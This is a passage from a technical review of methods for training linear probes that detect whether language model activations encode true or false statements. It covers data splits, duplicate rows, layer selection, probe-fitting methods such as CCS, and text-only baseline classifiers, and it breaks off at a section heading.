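The same two phases appeared when Ravfogel and colleagues trained small but otherwise ordinary transformers on English sentences from CounterFact. Each training text joined two statements that were either both true or both false. By the end of training, the last layer separated true from false statements almost perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues trained on one relation at a time, so the experiment does not show whether a direction learned from statements about languages would also work for statements about employers.

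In Llama-3-8B, a linear classifier on statements about which language a person speaks was more than 95% accurate in all middle and late layers. Some of this accuracy may come from recognising the languages, since the relation is lopsided. Other results are closer to what the hypothesis predicts. The correct answer was about 4.5 times as likely after two true sentences as after two false ones, and shifting the activations along the truth direction tended to raise its probability.

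The part of the account that depends on normalisation has less support. Ravfogel and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B, a model with public snapshots from throughout its training, and found no sign that normalisation created the separation. The signal built up gradually over many layers, and for much of training it rose alongside memorisation rather than after it. Larger models also have feed-forward networks, which are nonlinear too and give them other ways to turn a comparison into a direction. The paper presents its mechanism as one possible route, probably not the only one, and notes that the toy world has only one relation.

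If the broader idea is right, and the signal comes from comparing an answer with a remembered one, models that have memorised more of the facts should separate true from false answers better. Among the five Qwen2.5 models that Vicidomini tested, the AUROC of the single axis on CounterFact rose from 0.705 for the model that completed 28% of the facts correctly to 0.844 for the one that completed 40%. But the models that completed more facts were mostly larger as well, and the pattern does not hold across model families. OLMo-2-1B completed 33% and scored 0.616, while the chat version of Gemma-2-2B completed 34% and scored 0.876.

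Vicidomini also found that attention output separated true from false better than feed-forward output did in all 14 models, at the layer where truth was easiest to detect. This fits the toy model, in which attention does the comparing, but it is weak evidence because he took activations at the full stop, which information about the answer can reach only through attention.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It traced which components of Gemma-2-2B a truthfulness probe depends on and which ones next-word prediction depends on. Disabling the shared components reduced the probe's score by 93%. You would expect this drop if the model uses the same remembered answer to predict a word and to check one, but also if the probe only detects likely text.

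### Truth tracking or association

To produce a linear truth signal, the toy model needs only a table of memorised pairs and a way to compare an answer with the table. As Ravfogel and colleagues put it, "linear truth encoding can arise without any built-in semantics".

It is still reasonable to call this a simple form of truth tracking. A person asked whether Paris is the capital of France also compares the claim with memory, and gets the right result whenever the memory is right. But the toy model's "correct" answer is just the one that most often follows the subject in training. If most training text gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, Sydney would cancel and Canberra would leave a residue. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge a similar limit in their own data, since simple, uncontroversial statements can't be used to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

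The disagreement is about what the model compares the answer with. A toy world with one relation can't distinguish "the correct answer to this question" from "the word that goes with this subject". A real model could store both, and a probe could pick up either. If it picks up only the second, it detects familiarity, or what Marks and Tegmark call "close association". Such a probe would score false negated statements higher than true ones.

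Wrong answers that are closely associated with the subject should show whether a probe detects association or a comparison with the answer to the question, provided the model knows the right answer. The paired questions about Australia's capital and its largest city can test this. If the probe detects association, it should give Sydney a high score in both sentences. If it detects the comparison, it should give Sydney a high score only as the largest city.

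*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) comes close to this test. It divides models' false outputs into those that draw on real associations with the subject and those that don't. The associated errors looked much like correct facts internally, and detectors based on internal states reached an AUROC of only about 0.48 to 0.69 on them in LLaMA. The paper concludes that such detectors mainly register whether the model is recalling knowledge. But these errors were the model's own, and if the model has stored the wrong answer, a check against its memory would pass that answer too. The result is therefore a serious problem for detecting hallucinations, but it doesn't settle which comparison the probe picks up.

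Some evidence suggests that familiarity alone doesn't explain the separation. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used falsehoods that people of a past era believed, which should sound more familiar than arbitrary ones. The direction that separated these from claims that people of the era would also have considered false was almost at right angles to the truth direction. If the truth probe were mainly detecting how familiar a claim sounds, the two directions should overlap more. The paper still lists coherence and likelihood as things its truth probe may be tracking.

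Logic problems provide a stronger test because the model has to work out the answer from the premises rather than recall it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "yes" to every proposed conclusion. A probe on its activations still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on types of problem it had not been trained on. For 73 invalid conclusions that used essentially the same words as the valid ones, the AUROC was 0.897. Word associations can't easily explain that result, although word order might still help the probe tell them apart.

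So activations can probably hold a linear signal of correctness that goes beyond association, but a probe trained on capitals might not find it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a study of Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, cautions that its probes may have learned task-specific features or something else that correlates with the label. In a set of capitals, association correlates with the label almost perfectly.

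## Where to read the activation, how to split the data and how to fit the probe

How much a probe relies on association or on the answer word depends on which activation it reads, which rows it trains on and how the researcher fits its weights, as well as on the choice of facts.

### The token

Each layer only adds to the activation, so the embedding of "Paris" stays in the sum at the answer token unless a later layer cancels it. A probe at this position can therefore use the word itself as well as anything the model has computed about it. The full stop after the answer has the same embedding in every row, so any information about the answer that a probe detects there must have arrived through attention.

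Marks and Tegmark saw this problem when they read activations at the last word, where sentences ending in "China" clustered together. Reading at the full stop reduced it. They also had experimental evidence that the end of the statement is a good place to read the activation. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled example statements followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Then they replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from a prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the model's prediction moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

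The replacement had a clear effect at the city name, at the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and at the end of the whole prompt. Of these, the end of the statement is the best place to read the activation. The city name comes before the country, so the activation there can't yet depend on whether the statement is true. At the end of the prompt, the activation already encodes the model's answer, and converting it directly into a next-word prediction gives words like "true" and "True", so we would learn little more from a probe there than from asking the model.

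In LLaMA-2-70B, the full stop carried information about the whole statement for the city sentences but not for the Spanish translations, so the builder needs to check the position for each model and template. Reading the activation at the full stop makes the answer word less prominent, but attention can still copy the answer's identity there, so the builder still has to balance the answers.

Aiersilan read the last answer token, where the word's identity is most directly available.

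### The layer

Most studies fit one probe per layer and report the best layer. If the researcher picks that layer by its score on the test rows, the reported score is too high, because this favours layers that scored well on those rows by chance.

You can estimate the size of this effect for a probe with no signal. On 40 true and 40 false rows, its AUROC averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.065, so the best of 33 independent attempts would average about 0.63. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers are far from independent, since each one only adds to the last. Vicidomini's average of 0.588 with shuffled labels is a realistic estimate.

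Aiersilan set aside 40 rows for validation but defines the best layer as the one with the highest AUROC averaged over the training runs, and does not describe using the validation rows to choose it. Choosing the layer this way probably inflates the reported AUROC only slightly. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model (about 15 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 20 for Qwen) would lower AUROC by at most 0.02.

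On the 78 facts, the bigger problem is that the best layer means very little. Many layers reach an AUROC of 1.00 or close to it, and tiny differences decide which one comes first. Aiersilan acknowledges this, and the results show how far the choice can move:

| Criterion for the best layer, synthetic set | Llama (32 layers) | Mistral (32) | Qwen (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the linear probe | 32 | 18 | 17 |
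| AUROC of the small neural network | 28 | 20 | 18 |
| Distance between the true and false averages, relative to the spread within each group | 12 | 14 | 18 |

For Llama, the selected layer ranges from just over a third of the way through the model to the last layer. Another weakness of the distance criterion is that it chose layer 0 for Mistral on TruthfulQA, HaluEval-QA and FEVER. Layer 0 is the token's embedding, before the model has processed it. Aiersilan attributes this choice to the identity of the words. A probe at layer 0 has access only to the last answer token, so its score provides a rough token-only baseline without extra work.

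Layers with the same probe score may encode different things. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark compared statements like "The city of Paris is in France" with their negations. In early layers, the direction from false to true for the negated statements was opposite to that for the plain statements. Around layer 12 the two directions were at right angles, and in later layers they lined up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association and the later ones something closer to truth. These layers can't be distinguished using a benchmark with only plain statements, because a probe may score well at all of them.

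The safest approach is to fix the layer in advance or choose it on validation rows about facts that appear in neither the training nor the test rows. If the validation score is also saturated, a harder dataset will make the choice of layer more meaningful.

### Which rows to hold out

With 30 countries and each capital used once as a right answer and once as a wrong one, no rule based on the answer token alone can beat 50% on the whole set. On held-out rows, a lookup table from answer token to label scores well below 50%.

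Suppose the researcher holds out 12 of the 60 rows at random, six true and six false. One of them is "The capital of France is Paris". The only other row with "Paris" is false, and it is in the training set with probability 24/30 = 0.8. A lookup that has learned "Paris means false" then gets the held-out row wrong. In the other 20% of cases, it has never seen "Paris" and has to guess. Its expected accuracy is therefore

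0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

Brain-imaging researchers have encountered the same effect. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with two conditions, A and B, in four runs. A comes first in two runs and B comes first in the other two. If the measurement depends only on the order, and is 10 for whichever condition comes first and 20 for whichever comes second, both conditions average 15 and a t-test correctly finds no difference. If we hold out a run in which A came first, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3 in the remaining three, so a classifier trained on those runs learns that high values mean A. In the held-out run A is 10 and B is 20, so the classifier gets both wrong. The same happens whichever run we hold out, so the accuracy is 0%.

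The whole dataset is balanced, but removing a test set unbalances the training data. Görgen and colleagues recommend running the design variables through exactly the same analysis as the real data, which would expose this problem. For a truth benchmark, that means running the same classifier on the answer words, with the same split.

A score of 10% might look harmless, since no one would mistake it for a truth signal. But it can hide one. Take a probe whose weights are the average difference between true and false activations. Over all 30 pairs, the parts of the activations that depend only on the answer words cancel. If the researcher holds out France, with Paris as the right answer and Berlin as the wrong one, the other 29 pairs leave a remainder:

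w = t + (a(Berlin) − a(Paris))/29

Here t is the part that all pairs share, which we want the probe to find, and a(Paris) and a(Berlin) are the parts that belong to the words. If t has length 1 and is at right angles to the word parts, the held-out Paris sentence outscores the Berlin sentence by

1 − |a(Paris) − a(Berlin)|²/29

If the two words differ by a vector of length 5, the margin shrinks from 1 to 0.14. At length 6, it becomes −0.24, and the probe ranks the pair in the wrong order even though the truth signal is present.

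Holding out whole facts doesn't solve this, because "Paris" is still a wrong answer for some other country in the training set. The researcher has to hold out every row that contains the same answers, which is easy if the builder swapped capitals in pairs. For example, the four rows that combine France and Germany with Paris and Berlin can go into the test set together, and the remaining rows stay balanced. If the builder instead rotated all the capitals in one long cycle, each capital links two countries, so no group of countries can be separated from the rest without dropping rows.

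Splitting by relation is stricter. For example, a probe trained on capitals, symbols and authors and tested on planets can't rely on anything specific to the relations it was trained on.

| Held out together | What training and test rows can still share | Accuracy of a token lookup, 30 balanced capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Single rows | The fact, the answers and the relation | about 10% |
| Both rows of a fact | The answers and the relation | about 9% |
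| All rows with the same answers | The relation | 50% |
| All rows of a relation | Only what different relations have in common | 50% |

The figures apply when a fifth of the data is used for testing and no row occurs twice. For most benchmarks, splitting by answer is a sensible default because it prevents the probe from scoring well by memorising either a fact or a word. Splitting by relation is a harder test, but four relations allow only four such splits, and the planets contribute only 16 distinct rows.

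### When the same row is on both sides

Repeated rows raise the score. To fill the 400 rows of Aiersilan's synthetic set, the 156 distinct items would have to appear an average of about 2.6 times each. Aiersilan split the rows at random within each class and doesn't mention keeping rows about the same fact together.

It also doesn't mention reworded prompts or additional wrong answers, either of which could account for the gap without exact copies. Aiersilan has released the code, and anyone relying on the benchmark should check it for both first. The calculation below assumes that the benchmark has neither and that rows repeat at random.

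Of the 200 true rows, 140 go into training, and each is equally likely to be any of 78 items. The chance that a particular item is missing from all 140 is

(77/78)^140 ≈ 0.164

About 84% of the true test rows, and the same share of the false ones, have an identical copy in the training set. That is about 67 of the 80 test rows. The share is also 84% when the copies are spread as evenly as possible, so that every item appears two or three times.

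The copies contain identical text, so their activations are the same apart from small numerical differences. A probe that had only memorised its training rows would get the 67 copied rows right and about half of the other 13, for an accuracy of 0.92. Aiersilan's linear probe scored between 0.913 and 0.963.

The memorising probe could reach a high AUROC just as easily. If it gives high scores to the copied true rows, low scores to the copied false rows, and random scores in between to the rest, it can misrank a true-false pair only when neither row was copied. These pairs make up 0.164² ≈ 2.7% of the total, and it would rank half of them correctly. Its AUROC would therefore be 0.987, only slightly below the 0.998 to 1.00 that Aiersilan reports.

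The probe may well have learned a direction that also works for new facts, but the test can't distinguish this from relying on memory.

A very similar problem arises in studies that try to decode what a person is looking at from electrical activity at the scalp (EEG). Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, examined a dataset in which ten people each saw 72 images, 72 times per image. The images belonged to six categories, and researchers trained classifiers to identify the category. Kilgallen and colleagues found that 18 of the 19 papers using the dataset appeared to train and test on responses to the same images, so a classifier could score well by recognising the image.

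To measure the effect of this repetition, Kilgallen and colleagues trained each classifier once and tested it on two sets, one with new responses to images from training and one with responses to new images. They estimate that the repetition had inflated the published accuracies by 4.46% to 7.42%, with larger increases for more accurate classifiers. The classifiers could even "decode" categories made by grouping images arbitrarily. Repetition could inflate a truth probe's score by much more, since activations of the same sentence hardly differ, while EEG recordings of a person looking at the same image differ a lot because brain activity is noisy.

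The same double test would work for a truth benchmark. The researcher would fit the probe once, then compare its scores on copies of training rows and on new facts. Deleting the duplicates before splitting is simpler. In the running example, that leaves 156 rows, so a test set of one fifth would hold only about 16 facts. Cross-validation makes better use of such a small set. The researcher divides the facts into, say, five groups and tests on each group in turn after training on the other four, so every fact is tested exactly once. All rows that share an answer have to go in the same group.

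### Why fitting the training rows is no evidence

Memorising 280 rows sounds demanding, but for a linear probe it takes no effort at all. Cover's theorem, which Thomas Cover published in 1965, counts how many ways a linear classifier can divide a set of points. For N points with d coordinates each, the number of possible true/false labellings that some choice of weights and threshold reproduces is

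2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Three points on a sheet of paper have 2³ = 8 labellings, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, so a straight line can produce all of them. Four points have 16 labellings, but the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. For four points at the corners of a square, the two that fail are those that put diagonally opposite corners together.

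When N is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2^N, the number of all possible labellings. Activations have 4,096 coordinates in Llama and Mistral and 3,584 in Qwen, so 280 training rows are far fewer than d + 1, and a linear probe could fit them perfectly even if every label were random. With 4,096 coordinates, the training set needs more than 8,194 rows before a probe will probably fail to fit random labels perfectly. Marks and Tegmark's version of CounterFact, with 31,960 statements, is well above that number, but most paired benchmarks are not.

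The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no point lines up with the others in a special way. Exact copies violate this assumption, and no probe can give two copies different labels. Four sentences with swapped capitals would also violate it if the activation were only the sum of a country part and a capital part, no matter how many coordinates the activation had.

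Perfect accuracy on the training rows is therefore uninformative. Many directions separate the true rows from the false ones, and the fitting method determines which one the researcher gets.

### Logistic regression and difference of means

Logistic regression, which fits the sigmoid formula to the labels, is the usual choice. If a direction separates the training rows perfectly, scaling up the weights along it always improves the fit, so the weights keep growing during training. Their direction gradually approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Researchers usually stop training early or penalise large weights.

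Marks and Tegmark point out that this direction can differ from the one along which the model represents truth. Suppose that truth moves an activation by (1, 0) and falsehood by (−1, 0). Some unrelated feature, such as how common a name is, moves it by (1.2, 1.6) or (−1.2, −1.6):

| Statement | Activation | Score with w = (1, 0) | Score with w = (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, common name | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 0.8 |
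| True, rare name | (−0.2, −1.6) | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| False, common name | (0.2, 1.6) | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| False, rare name | (−2.2, −1.6) | −2.2 | −0.8 |

The weights (1, 0) point along the truth direction, but with a threshold of zero they misclassify two of the four statements because the names also affect the score. Logistic regression would find (0.8, −0.6), which cancels the effect of the names and classifies all four statements correctly, but points about 37 degrees away from the truth direction.

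Difference of means, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing, subtracts the average false activation from the average true one and uses the result as w. Here the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so w is (2, 0), which points along the truth direction. The method has much less freedom to memorise individual rows because it only computes two averages.

To get the accuracy back, Marks and Tegmark multiply w by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary within the true group and within the false group. In the example, this turns (1, 0) into roughly (0.8, −0.6). They use the correction only when the test data come from the same dataset as the training data, because interference may differ in other datasets. A benchmark of 280 rows is too small to estimate how 4,096 coordinates vary together, so the matrix has no inverse unless the researcher adds a stabilising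 term.

Difference of means worked about as well as logistic regression on new datasets in the two larger LLaMA-2 models, and worse in the smallest. Its directions also influenced the models' answers more in most of the tests. For a paired benchmark, it makes sense to fit both. If logistic regression scores much higher than difference of means on held-out facts, interference like that in the table is one possible reason. If it scores much higher only when the test set contains copies of training rows, memorisation is more likely.

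Aiersilan fitted the linear probe with logistic regression, using a standard optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. Training made 30 passes over 280 rows in batches of 128, which is about 90 steps. The optimiser moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, so the constant b could shift by only about 0.09 in total. That might be one reason the probe ranked the rows almost perfectly but put several on the wrong side of the threshold.

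### Contrast-consistent search

Unlike these two methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS) doesn't need labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* for cases in which people don't know the right answers. A benchmark has labels, so that reason for using CCS doesn't apply, but one step of the method is useful on its own.

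CCS starts from yes–no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and feeds each one to the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The two activations differ because the words differ and because only one answer is true. Burns and colleagues subtract the average of all "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This removes the effect of the word, which is the same in every activation in the group. If "Yes" is right for half of the questions, each average includes equal numbers of true and false answers, so subtracting it preserves the truth signal.

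The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), and CCS adjusts the weights to minimise the average over all questions of

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to close to one, and the second is small when either probability is close to zero. For p(yes) = 0.9 and p(no) = 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04. If the probe gave 0.5 to everything, the first term would be zero, but the second would penalize it by 0.25.

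Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Reading the answer from the model's output averaged 67.2% after calibration, and logistic regression with labels averaged 83.7%. CCS can't determine which end of its direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried it both ways round and reported the higher accuracy. This favours CCS slightly, since random guessing on 80 questions would average about 54.5% under the same rule.

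Two methods adapt the subtraction to a set with answers like Paris and Berlin. The first turns each statement into a question, such as "Is Berlin the capital of France?", and reads the activation at "Yes" or "No". The second subtracts from each activation the average for its own answer word. The averages must be grouped by word and never by label, because subtracting the average true activation from the true rows and the average false activation from the false rows would remove the difference that the probe is meant to find.

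If each capital has just one true and one false row, subtracting their average activation also makes the two activations exact opposites. A probe with its threshold at zero that has learned the label of one row will then automatically get the other right, so both rows have to be on the same side of the split.

The central claim for CCS was that few features other than truth would satisfy its two conditions. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them. For example, suppose a probe outputs p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 if the question mentions an animal, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero, its minimum. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or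 that training would find them.

Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show that CCS training can find probes for features other than the intended one. In one experiment, they gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS distinguished positive from negative reviews well before the change, but its accuracy fell to 50% afterwards. Depending on their random starting weights, many of the probes instead identified which word the prompt ended in with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

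Both versions of each prompt ended with the same word, so that word's direct contribution should cancel when CCS compares them. The probe could have used the word only if the activation also encoded a combination of the word and the proposed answer. Subtracting averages doesn't remove such combinations, and Farquhar and colleagues note that it only partly removes even the difference between the two answers. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses this by adding a clustering step to the normalisation to remove other prominent features too.

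For a benchmark with reliable labels, the objection is a good reason to prefer a supervised probe. Labels rule out features like "Banana" that are unrelated to the labels, but no fitting method, supervised or not, can rule out features that correlate with truth throughout the dataset.

### How uncertain a score on 80 rows is

Even with a clean split, accuracy measured on 80 test rows is imprecise. The standard error of an accuracy p on n independent rows is √(p(1 − p)/n). The linear probe on Llama has an accuracy of 0.933, with a standard error of 0.028 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.86 to 0.97. The three models' accuracies on the synthetic set are therefore too close to rank the models.

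AUROC is no more precise. Llama scored 0.914 on TruthfulQA, with 40 true and 40 false test rows. A standard approximation by Hanley and McNeil gives that score a standard error of about 0.033 and an interval from roughly 0.85 to 0.98. Aiersilan reports that the AUROC had a standard deviation of at most 0.025 between training runs, but this doesn't include the uncertainty from having only a few dozen facts.

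These formulas break down for a perfect score, where they give a standard error of zero. It is more useful to ask how high the true error rate could be if the probe made no mistakes on n independent rows. The 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Independent test rows, all correct | True error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 13 | 21% |

If the rows repeat at random, the 80 test rows cover only about 50 different facts, and two rows about the same fact are hardly independent. Only about 13 of the 80 have no copy in the training set. A probe that got all 13 right could still get one in five new items wrong.

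These intervals will narrow with more facts, but not with more training runs. Measuring an accuracy of about 0.93 to within two percentage points takes around 600 independent test rows.

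## Baselines that cannot know the facts

A precise score on a clean split can still come from wording or from the probe's capacity to memorise. You can estimate how much these contribute by running other classifiers on the same rows and split, without giving them the facts that the language model has learned. Any score these baselines reach above chance is possible without a truth signal, so the probe has to beat them clearly.

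| Baseline | Input | What a score above chance means |
|---|---|---|
| Token-only lookup | The answer token | Some words are mostly right answers or mostly wrong ones |
| Bag of words or TF-IDF | Every word in the text, without the order | Word choice predicts the label |
| Surface features | Length, negations, hedging and so on | True and false answers differ in style |
| Probe on the embedding layer | The answer token's vector before the first layer | The kind of word predicts the label, even for new words |
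| Probe on an untrained network | Activations from a copy of the model with random weights | The text and the split are enough, without any learned facts |
| Random labels | The real activations, with labels unrelated to truth | The probe can score well by memorising, or the procedure inflates scores |

### Classifiers that receive only text

The token-only lookup scores each test row by the share of training rows with the same answer token that are true. If the token doesn't occur in training, the row gets 0.5. This baseline averages 68% on the whole set when the builder draws wrong answers at random from the other capitals, and 50% when each capital appears once as a right answer and once as a wrong one.

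A baseline score far below 50% is a warning too. It means the split has unbalanced the training rows, as in the earlier example where the lookup got 10%. The researcher should repair the split rather than report a large gap between the probe and the baseline.

A bag-of-words classifier takes a sentence's word counts as input, and logistic regression gives each word a weight. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) makes rare words count for more by multiplying each count by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. If "capital" occurs in all 60 sentences of a dataset about capitals, it gets log(60/60) = 0, while "Paris", which occurs in two, gets log(60/2) ≈ 3.4. The other words that every sentence shares also get 0, so only the country and the answer keep nonzero values.

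Logistic regression then adds a weight for the country to a weight for the capital, so it has the same limits as the earlier rule that adds two numbers. It can't get more than 75% right if the builder swapped capitals between pairs of countries, and it can only memorise if the builder rotated the capitals in a long cycle.

A classifier that also receives longer sequences, such as "France is Paris", can memorise whole facts. If the rows of the 78-fact benchmark repeat at random, as assumed earlier, this classifier could reach about 0.92 accuracy on its test rows without any language model.

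### Six features and no question

In benchmarks with longer answers, surface features reveal much more about which answers are true. *Judging by the Cover* (September 2026) reduces each answer to six numbers. Two of them concern negation: whether the answer starts with one, and how many it contains. The other four are the length in words, the average length of a token, the amount of hedging, and the share of words that are different from one another (the type–token ratio). The classifier is a logistic regression that never receives the question.

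On TruthfulQA's 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer, these features reached an AUROC of 0.715 and an accuracy of 68.9%. Negation contributed most of the signal. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, probably because the truthful reply to a question about a misconception is often "No".

The same six features scored 0.821 on MedHallu, a set of medical questions, and 0.973 on HaluEval QA, where answer length is the main clue. They also gave a clear signal on FEVER.

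Aiersilan's linear probe scored about 0.19 above the six features on TruthfulQA, but only about 0.025 above them on HaluEval-QA. The gaps are approximate because Aiersilan used 400 rows per dataset and drew the wrong answers for TruthfulQA at random. Still, the TruthfulQA result is better evidence that the activations contain information that isn't evident from the text, even though the probe scored lower on that dataset.

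### Removing the pairs that leak

*Judging by the Cover* also introduces an algorithm, Audit-Prune, that deletes pairs until the six features stop working:

1. Standardise the features, fit the logistic regression to the remaining pairs and compute its AUC.
2. If the AUC is at or below a chosen threshold, go to step 4. Otherwise, score each pair by how far its two answers differ in the direction that the whole dataset leans.
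3. Remove a pair with a high score and return to step 1.
4. Go through the removed pairs and put back any whose return keeps the AUC at or below the threshold.

If true answers in the dataset open with "No" more often than false ones, a pair in which only the true answer opens with "No" will get a high score and is likely to be pruned. Negation adds nothing to the score of a pair in which only the false answer opens with "No", so that pair is likely to stay. The pruned set therefore still contains negations, but they are spread more evenly over true and false answers.

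Refitting after every removal is necessary. With one fixed order of removal, the AUC never fell below 0.583, probably because other features become the best clue once the most obvious pairs are gone. With refitting and a threshold of 0.53, Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs and lowered the AUC to 0.528. The 95% interval (0.503 to 0.557) is still above 0.5, so a trace of the signal remains, as expected when the procedure stops as soon as the AUC falls below the threshold. On the resulting set, TruthfulQA-476, 14 open-weight models rank in almost the same order as on the full set (rank correlation 0.915).

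A low audit score only covers the features in the audit, so TruthfulQA-476 could still contain words or phrasings that correlate with the label. *Judging by the Cover* tested for reliance on surface cues by training nine classifiers on the full and pruned versions and running them on 131 new questions where the false answer has the style of a true one. Five classifiers did significantly better when trained on the pruned version. ModernBERT, a small text model, went from 61.8% to 73.3%, and Llama-3.2-3B went from 26.7% to 45.0%. Llama was still wrong more often than right, so either the pruned data still contained some cues or Llama hadn't learned enough from it to recognise the misconceptions.

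### Text similarity and attention on HaluEval

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 detection methods on six datasets and used a text-only score as a control. On the four datasets where the benchmark supplies the answers, the control reached an AUROC of 0.98 (HaluEval), 0.89 (a set of legal questions), 0.71 (MedHallu) and 0.69 (TruthfulQA). They flagged a method as exploiting the text if its AUROC was within 0.05 of the control's. Two of their own methods scored 1.00 on HaluEval and were flagged. Most methods were close to chance on answers that models had written freely.

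The control is hard to reproduce from the paper. The printed formula is

s = cos(tfidf(false answer), tfidf(reference answer))

where the cosine is 1 for texts with the same mix of words and 0 for texts with no words in common. This compares the two answers of a pair with each other and gives one number per pair. It does not say how to score a single answer. If both answers get the pair's number, the AUROC is 0.5. If each answer is instead compared with the reference, the correct one matches itself, so the AUROC would be 1.0, or very close to it, on every paired dataset. Neither reading produces 0.69 or 0.98.

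Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report conflicting scores for DRIFT, the probe they introduce. It scores 0.55 on MedHallu in the main results and 0.89 in the table meant to verify them. Their version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored 0.54 on HaluEval with a 70-billion-parameter Llama, while Aiersilan's very similar probe scored 0.998 with a much smaller one. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe prompts that contain both the correct and the false answer, which may explain the difference.

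The flag is useful, but it supports a weaker conclusion than they draw from it. They attribute any flagged score to the way the benchmark was built. A perfect truth detector would also score 1.00 on HaluEval, though, and get the same flag. A text score of 0.98 means that a high score on this dataset can't show whether a probe detects truth or picks up on the way the benchmark was built.

Aiersilan ran no text-only baseline, but one of the other detectors, attention entropy, is close to being one. It measures how widely the last answer token spreads its attention. Each attention head gives every token in the text a weight p, the weights sum to 1, and the entropy is −Σ p log p. Ten equal weights give 2.3, twenty give 3.0, and a single weight of 1 gives 0. In the first layer, the average entropy over all heads separated true from false answers on HaluEval-QA with an AUROC of 0.941 for Llama,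 0.902 for Mistral and 0.866 for Qwen.

First-layer attention weights depend only on the identity and position of the tokens, since no earlier layer has added anything to their vectors, so they can't reflect a fact that the model has recalled. Aiersilan attributes the result to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the evidence passage supports the answer. Answer length might also explain it, because a longer answer gives the last token more words to spread its attention over. False answers had the higher entropy, so length would produce this pattern if HaluEval's false answers are longer. This is an inference from the surface-feature audit, and Aiersilan did not test it. A researcher could check by trimming the dataset until true and false answers have the same lengths and then recomputing the entropy scores.

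### What single-token pairs pass automatically

If both answers in a pair are one word long and neither is a negation or a hedge, five of the six surface features are the same for both, and only token length can differ. "Berlin", for example, has one more letter than "Paris". Length would predict the label if the wrong answers came from a pool of longer names, but using every answer once as a true answer and once as a false one removes this difference over the whole set. The similarity formula in *PARALLAX* cannot predict the label either, because two different single words always have a cosine of 0.

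A set like the 78 facts therefore passes these audits easily. It can still fail the token-only lookup if its answers are unbalanced, or fail a text classifier that memorises whole sentences if rows repeat. It can also have flaws that only a classifier with access to the model's vectors can detect.

### The embedding layer and the untrained network

For the embedding-layer baseline, the researcher fits the same probe to the answer token's vector before the first layer. Unlike the lookup, this probe can generalise to new words, because similar words have similar vectors. Suppose the wrong answers are cities that aren't capitals, and no answer appears in both the training and test rows. The lookup has no entries for the test words, so it scores 50% even if the answer words alone could predict the label. The embedding-layer probe may learn what the vectors of capitals have in common, and could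 then identify new capitals without any information about the country.

The baseline has to use the answer token even if the main probe uses the full stop, because the full stop's embedding is the same in every row and always gives a score of 0.5. If the answer has several tokens, the researcher should also try the average of their vectors, since the last token may be only a fragment.

Aiersilan fitted a probe at the embedding layer for all four datasets but shows the scores only in plots. The published code includes precomputed results, which should contain the numbers. Looking them up may be the easiest missing check for the 78 facts.

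For the untrained-network baseline, the researcher repeats the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights, as at the start of training. Random attention still brings information about the country to the answer token, and random feed-forward networks mix it nonlinearly with information about the capital. A linear probe can use these mixtures to memorise individual facts, which adding one weight for the country and one for the capital can't always do. But the random network has no record of which capital belongs to which country, so the probe should score about 50% on new facts with balanced answers.

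Because the 78-fact benchmark repeats rows, a probe on an untrained copy of Llama could learn those rows if training ran for long enough, and could come close to the accuracy that Aiersilan reports for the trained models. Comparing the two accuracies would show how much of the reported accuracy depends on the model having learned the facts.

### Random labels and control tasks

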